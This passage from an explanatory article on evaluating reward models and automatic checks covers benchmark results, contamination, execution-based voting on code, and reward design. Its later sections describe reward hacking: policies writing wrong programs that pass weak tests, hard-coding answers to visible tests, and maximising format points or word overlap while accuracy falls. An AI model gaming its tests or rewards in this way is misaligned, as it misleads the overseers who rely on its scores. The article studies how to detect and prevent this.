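| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
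| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 91.9 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 97.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, experimental version | 97.8 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 97.6 | 93.5 |

The older Gemma model scores slightly higher on RewardBench than the newer Qwen3-8B model, although its hard accuracy on RM-Bench is 28 points lower. A developer who relied on RewardBench would have missed this difference. RewardBench 2 ranks Qwen3-8B higher, but by only 3 points. It also ranks the Gemma model far above the smallest Qwen3 model, which is better at choosing plain correct answers over polished wrong ones but worse at most other things.

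Malik and colleagues also found that training data affects which errors a reward model can detect. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.4% on factuality when they trained it on the Tulu 3 mixture and 62.5% when they trained it on the Skywork collection. The Skywork version scored higher on the section that tests whether an answer stays on topic, with 92.3% compared with 76.2% for the Tulu version.

### Predicting best-of-n and RLHF results

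Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it works in best-of-n selection. They had 113 reward models choose from 16 answers to each prompt, across seven sets of tasks that included maths, coding and factual questions. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, and the benchmark's factuality section predicted them best.

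The benchmark was much less useful for RLHF. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they were built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

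Other benchmarks had the same limitation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse RLHF results.

The evidence that RM-Bench predicts policy performance is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' performance on maths, coding and safety tasks (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). The abstract calls RM-Bench's correlation strong, but with only four policies, even the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. The researchers also used normal accuracy for coding and hard accuracy for the other tasks, which gave them some freedom to find a better fit.

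A second test addresses polish more directly. Among the same four pairs of models, those with higher hard accuracy in chat had policies that lost less of their score when an evaluation adjusted for length and Markdown. A useful test of polish should predict this, but four pairs are too few to establish the relationship.

### Overlap with the training data

Contamination means that test material has entered the training data, so a reward model can score well because it has seen the prompts or answers before. In late 2024, the RewardBench team told the developers of the original Skywork collection that about 5,000 of its prompts might overlap with the benchmark. The team suspected that the language model that generated those prompts had been trained on them.

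Liu and colleagues at Skywork confirmed the overlap with a script that looks for shared sequences of seven or more words. It flagged 5,402 prompts in the collection, which matched 673 of RewardBench's prompts. After they removed the matching pairs from the most affected part of their data, 445 flagged prompts remained. Another widely used collection, Preference 700K, had 15,349.

When the developers retrained two reward models on the cleaned data, their RewardBench scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. The overlap is well documented, but there is no evidence that it inflated these scores. Shared prompts help most when the answers and labels also match, and the developers suspect that many of the removed pairs had preference labels that conflicted with RewardBench's. The removed pairs also came from the part of the collection with the stray marker, so removing them may have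 weakened that shortcut.

Simple matching can remove too many or too few prompts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed exact matches, but removed partial matches only if the two prompts also shared a specific detail, such as a title or a named person. This removed 27 of 12,999 prompts, though it could still miss paraphrased questions.

Release dates offer another way to check for contamination. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used base models from January 2025, so it left out RewardBench and tested on RewardBench 2, which was released that June. The base models can't have been trained on the released benchmark, but preference data collected later could still contain examples from it.

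### A test that reports conflicts separately

A developer can build a smaller test for a particular use from new questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer in plain and polished versions. People with sources and enough time verify the answers before anyone changes the style, and the developer then checks that the restyling hasn't changed the claims in either answer. Examples of the same kind would fill the gap in training data.

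In test comparisons made from these four answers, the correct answer can be more polished than the wrong one, less polished, or equally polished. The developer should report results for each of these three kinds separately. The results below are invented and include one comparison of each kind for each of 400 questions.

| Comparison | Questions | Correct answer scores higher | 95% confidence interval |
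|---|---|---|---|
| Polished correct against plain wrong | 400 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Same style | 400 | 78% | 74–82% |
| Plain correct against polished wrong | 400 | 60% | 55–65% |

The approximate interval for an accuracy p measured on n questions is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 questions, 5 with 400, and 3 with about 1,070. The developer should count questions rather than comparisons. RM-Bench's hard chat accuracy uses 549 comparisons from 183 prompts, and the three comparisons for each prompt share the same facts and the same error. For the Skywork model's 33.9%, the margin is 4 points if all 549 comparisons are treated as independent and 7 if only the prompts are counted. Repeatedly resampling whole prompts, with all their comparisons, gives a better estimate of the margin than either method.

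The gap between the first and last rows measures how much polish affects the reward model, and it needs its own interval. Suppose 130 questions are right only when polish favours the correct answer, and 10 are right only when polish favours the wrong one. The gap is (130 − 10) / 400 = 30 points, with a margin of

1.96 × √((130 + 10)/400 − 0.30²) / √400 ≈ 5 points

A single combined accuracy can hide this gap, as it did with the hundred invented pairs. For example, the correct answer might be the more polished one in 90% of test pairs and the less polished one in the other 10%. If accuracy stays at 90% on the first group but drops from 60% to 30% on the second, combined accuracy falls only from 87% to 84%.

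Each kind of polish needs its own set of pairs. RM-Bench covers length and Markdown, but not confident wording or citations, and it mentions a reward model that strongly prefers code without any explanation. The developer should also keep results for different subjects separate, so that easy safety questions can't raise the average as they did in 2024. The questions should stay private, and the developer should check all new training data for them. Benchmark scores predict RLHF results poorly, so the last step is to have the reward model choose among answers from the developer's own policy, then check whether the chosen answers are correct.

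## Code judged by running it, and the limits of automatic checks

The most direct way to find out whether the code in an answer works is to run it. This is a task-based check, which tests whether an answer does its job rather than whether someone prefers it. A person who only reads the answer has to guess from how tidy the code looks and how well the text explains it, and a language model can write tidy, well-explained code that is wrong.

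Kabir and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Participants preferred the human answer 65.18% of the time and found the human answers more correct, concise and useful. They preferred ChatGPT's answer the other 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of those answers contained misinformation. Participants also overlooked a lot of the misinformation. In interviews, the main reasons that emerged were ChatGPT's polite language, articulate textbook style and comprehensiveness, which made participants lower their guard.

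The error rate is for ChatGPT in 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current models. Preferring an answer that contains misinformation also isn't always a mistake, because the human answer may contain errors too. The interviews are likely to stay relevant longer, since a polite tone and a textbook style don't affect whether a program runs.

### Voting after both programs have run

In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a public voting site that runs code before anyone votes on it. A visitor asks for a program, such as a web page or a small game, and two unnamed models each write one. The site installs the libraries each program needs and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. It shows the two results side by side only when both programs have finished, so that voters don't favour a model for being faster. Visitors can click through the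 page, play the game, or edit the code and try again. They then vote for one program, call a tie or mark both as bad, and can add separate verdicts on points such as correctness and efficiency.

Over five months from February 2025, the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models. The researchers ranked the models using 4,731 votes, all from conversations that had at least two turns and in which code had run.

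Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably, but the paper tests this on model judges instead of people. Fifteen models predicted the human votes, first from the code alone and then from the code and the programs' output. Thirteen were more accurate with the output. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. Seeing the output can also make a judge less accurate, as with InternVL3-78B, which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Guessing among the three options would score about 33%.

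The median judge gained about 14 points on diagrams, 6 on problem solving and 3 on web design. This may be because a screenshot can show whether a diagram is right but not whether a web page's buttons work. The voters had also seen the programs run, so the output gave the judges the same information as the voters. Better predictions of the votes therefore don't show that the judges became better at recognising correct code.

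The paper comes closest to comparing human votes with and without execution when it compares rankings. BigCodeArena's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the coding ranking on Chatbot Arena, where voters compare the text of the answers, but only 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which scores Python programs with automatic tests. The researchers attribute the lower figure to BigCodeBench's restriction to Python. With at most ten models in each comparison, the gap could easily be due to chance. The sites also have different voters and requests, so neither figure isolates the effect of running the code.

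### Agreement between voters and experts

To check the votes, the researchers gave 470 of the conversations to two programmers with more than five years of experience. The programmers had to run every program, try it out carefully and vote within ten minutes. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the original voters. On Search Arena, experts had agreed with users on 68% of the votes that were not ties, though the questions there were very different.

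High agreement makes random or careless voting unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the winning programs were correct. The voters and experts judged what they could see by trying a program for a few minutes. Suppose a budgeting tool adds up expenses correctly until someone enters a refund. If nobody enters one, all three people will wrongly agree that the tool works.

Most visitors did very little testing. In 5,557 recorded sessions, 72.0% of interactions with a program lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Longer testing wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues spent about nine minutes per program and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs written by the model after RLHF.

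Running a program can also reveal a new kind of polish, in how its output looks. Web design made up 36.1% of the requests on BigCodeArena, and its output is mostly visual. In one case from the paper, a user asked for an event planner, checked that its form worked, then complained that the page looked boring and asked for more emojis and "fun graphics". The request was reasonable, but a vote cast at that point may depend more on the graphics than on whether the planner saves the right date.

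### Choosing a check

A check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression is better, but which one is possible depends on the answer.

| Answer | Suitable check | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Hidden tests | Failures on inputs that no test covers |
| Maths with a definite result | Comparison with a reference answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right result |
| Factual claim with a citation | Reading the cited source | Mistakes in the source |
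| Advice, analysis and other work without an automatic test | Blind comparison by experts | Mistakes that the experts share |

Tests for code should be hidden from the policy. If the policy can see that the input 7 should give 49, it can write a program that returns 49 for that input and does nothing else useful.

To compare a maths answer with a reference, a program first has to find the answer in the text. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models on small budgets, describes two common shortcuts that cause errors. One is to take the last number in the response, which may come from an intermediate step. The other is to compare answers as strings of characters, which marks 1/2 as wrong when the reference is 0.5. Verma recommends asking for the final answer in a fixed place, not guessing if it isn't there, and comparing values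 instead of characters.

In one of Verma's own evaluations, the trained model seemed broken because it had used all 512 of its allowed tokens on reasoning before reaching a final answer, and the checking program had picked up a number from the middle. When Verma raised the limit, turned off the model's reasoning mode and used a strict parser, the same model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% before training. That one-point gain is well within the noise for 200 questions, so the first evaluation had shown a failure where training had barely changed the score.

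Checking a factual claim requires opening the source and seeing whether it supports the claim, which Search Arena did automatically for the links in its sample. If the source could be wrong or out of date, the claim also needs a second source.

### Blind comparison by experts

When no automatic test exists, experts have to judge the answers, and their instructions need to keep polish from deciding the result. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow. The paper studies whether language models abandon correct answers when a prompt contains a misleading hint, and it uses human annotators to check its automatic scoring.

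All the annotators had at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They saw a task and two responses labelled A and B, without knowing which models had written them or how the automatic scorer had marked them. Correctness came first, and length, fluency, politeness and formatting could count only if the responses were otherwise tied. Annotators could choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge", and they rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

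On questions without a hint, annotators called a tie in 38.0% of comparisons and chose "both bad / cannot judge" in another 11.2%. If the instructions had forced a choice, nearly half of the labels would have recorded something other than a difference in correctness, and style is an obvious candidate.

The annotators' verdicts matched the automatic scores in 94.9% of all 1,500 comparisons. But the annotators could see the reference answer, because the purpose was to test the scorer. The result therefore shows that people can follow these instructions when they know the right answer, not how many errors experts would find without the reference answer. Only one person judged each pair, so the data also can't show how often two annotators would agree.

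A developer using the protocol without reference answers would need to give experts sources and enough time, and have at least two of them independently mark each answer as correct or incorrect before anyone compares the pair. The developer should also record "both bad" and "cannot judge" separately.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

An automatic test removes the rater's impression but has errors of its own. If a wrong program fails on a share f of all possible inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

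(1 − f)ⁿ

A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes two such tests 90% of the time. It passes 34 tests, about the average for an APPS problem, 17% of the time.

How strongly passing tests indicates that a program is correct also depends on how often the policy writes correct programs. Suppose a fifth of its programs are correct and each of the others fails on 5% of inputs. Among the programs that pass two tests, 22% are correct, hardly more than the 20% before testing. Among those that pass 34 tests, 59% are correct. Reaching 98% would take about 100 tests.

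Real tests are not chosen at random. A good tester picks inputs that tend to break programs, such as an empty list or a negative number, so ten careful tests may find more bugs than a hundred random ones. Easy tests catch fewer bugs than the formula suggests, and the reward in the APPS experiment used the two easiest tests for each problem.

Weak tests do more harm when their results are used to train a model. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so the policy learns to write more programs like it. Wrong programs can then make up a growing share of those that pass.

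### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely cited coding benchmarks, has 500 problems from real open-source projects. In each one, a model has to fix a reported issue, and the fix counts if it passes the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

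Tests can reject a correct solution when they are written to fit one particular fix. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the issue report never mentioned. A model that solves the problem but words the message differently then fails, just like a model that didn't understand the problem.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, and bad tests are one reason models fail. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would be 16% of the benchmark, which is enough to hide or reverse the difference between two strong models.

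A flawed test does more damage in training than in a ranking. A developer might build preference pairs by testing two programs and labelling the one that passes as the winner. If the tests reject a correct program and accept a wrong one, the label is backwards, and no human rater is there to notice. Verma makes the same point about maths. If a parser marks correct answers wrong for cosmetic reasons, the model learns to imitate what the parser accepts.

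Developers can measure both kinds of error before using a set of tests. They can collect several correct solutions, written independently so that they differ in their details, and count how many the tests reject. They can then plant known errors in those solutions and count how many still pass. This takes little work compared with collecting preference labels, but it needs repeating whenever the tests change.

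### Points for format

Developers often reward a model for presentation as well as correctness. On a hard task, a model may almost never get the answer right, so they add a few points for something easier, such as putting the final answer in the required place. Verma describes how the format score can then climb to its maximum while accuracy stays close to zero. The total reward rises throughout, so the run appears to be going well.

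Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and the right format 0.2. If the developer adds the two, a wrong answer still scores 0.2 when its format is right. In the training method Verma mostly uses, the policy writes several answers per question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If it writes eight wrong answers and four have the right format, the average is 0.1, so training favours those four even though they are as wrong as the rest.

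The alternative is to multiply:

reward = correctness × (1 + 0.2 × format)

A correct answer still scores 1.2 with the right format and 1 without it, but every wrong answer scores 0. With these eight wrong answers, the policy now gets no reward for format, but it also learns nothing from the question. For tasks where correct answers are very rare, Verma suggests first training the model on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

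In a more elaborate example of the problem, logged in the same book, Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The reward combined a score for the answer, points for wording that matched the retrieved passages, and penalties for behavior such as repeated searches. By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training later collapsed, and it collapsed again after Verma doubled the limit on response length.

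The score for the answer was F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Verma's remedy multiplies all the extras by a factor that grows with F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × extras

The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. The table compares the two rewards for an answer with no extras and for one with extras worth 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration.

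| Answer | Extras added | Extras multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of 0, with extras | 0.60 | 0 |
| F1 of 0.5, no extras | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 of 0.5, with extras | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| F1 of 1, no extras | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 of 1, with extras | 1.60 | 1.44 |

Adding the scores ranks a completely wrong answer that looks well researched above a partly right one, and a partly right answer with extras above a perfect answer without them. Multiplying the scores ranks both pairs correctly.

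The formula still uses F1 to measure correctness. If the reference is "Neil Armstrong", the wrong answer "Lance Armstrong" has an F1 of 0.5 and receives nearly a third of the bonuses. The formula shrinks penalties as well as bonuses, so a wrong answer with an F1 of 0 receives no penalty for twenty pointless searches.

Verma's evidence for the remedy is suggestive. A version without the multiplier also survived training but did worse, so the multiplier seems to have improved the results without being the only thing that kept the run stable. The book also describes the reward of 0.50 as the F1 score alone in one chapter and as the overall training reward in another. If F1 stayed at 0.50 while exact matches became rarer, word overlap was part of the problem, and multiplying by it would only partly help. Verma calculates that establishing a difference of 5 points takes about 16 runs of each version,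 which is more than a small project can usually run.

### Checks to keep out of training

Verma detected the fall in accuracy from 26.8% to 19.9% only by measuring accuracy separately from the reward. A check that is part of the reward can't be used to detect such a fall, because a score raised by training may mean either that the policy does the task better or that it has found answers the check wrongly accepts. OpenAI had a similar problem with the April 2025 GPT-4o update, when its A/B tests relied partly on the kind of user rating that the update had been trained to improve.

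With code, a developer can use some of the tests in the reward and hold out the rest. If the programs pass 95% of the training tests and 93% of the held-out ones, there is little sign that the policy has exploited the tests. If the held-out pass rate is only 70%, the policy may have exploited the training tests, and a person should read the programs that pass those but fail the held-out ones.

Reserved tests work less well if the same person wrote both them and the training tests with the same idea of what could go wrong. If neither set includes a negative number, a program that fails on every negative number can still have a high pass rate on both. At least one reserved check should therefore be of a different kind. Expert review suits this role, partly because it is too slow and expensive to score every answer in training anyway.

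A reserved check can also become less reliable even if it is never part of the reward. Developers save many versions of a model during training and tend to keep the one with the best held-out score, which favours versions that were lucky on those questions. One of Verma's saved models answered 66.7% of about 36 TriviaQA questions correctly, and 55.6% in a test of 500. The margin of error with 36 questions is about 16 points, so a difference of this size is unsurprising. A larger set helps, but the safest estimate comes from questions that the developer uses once, after choosing the model.
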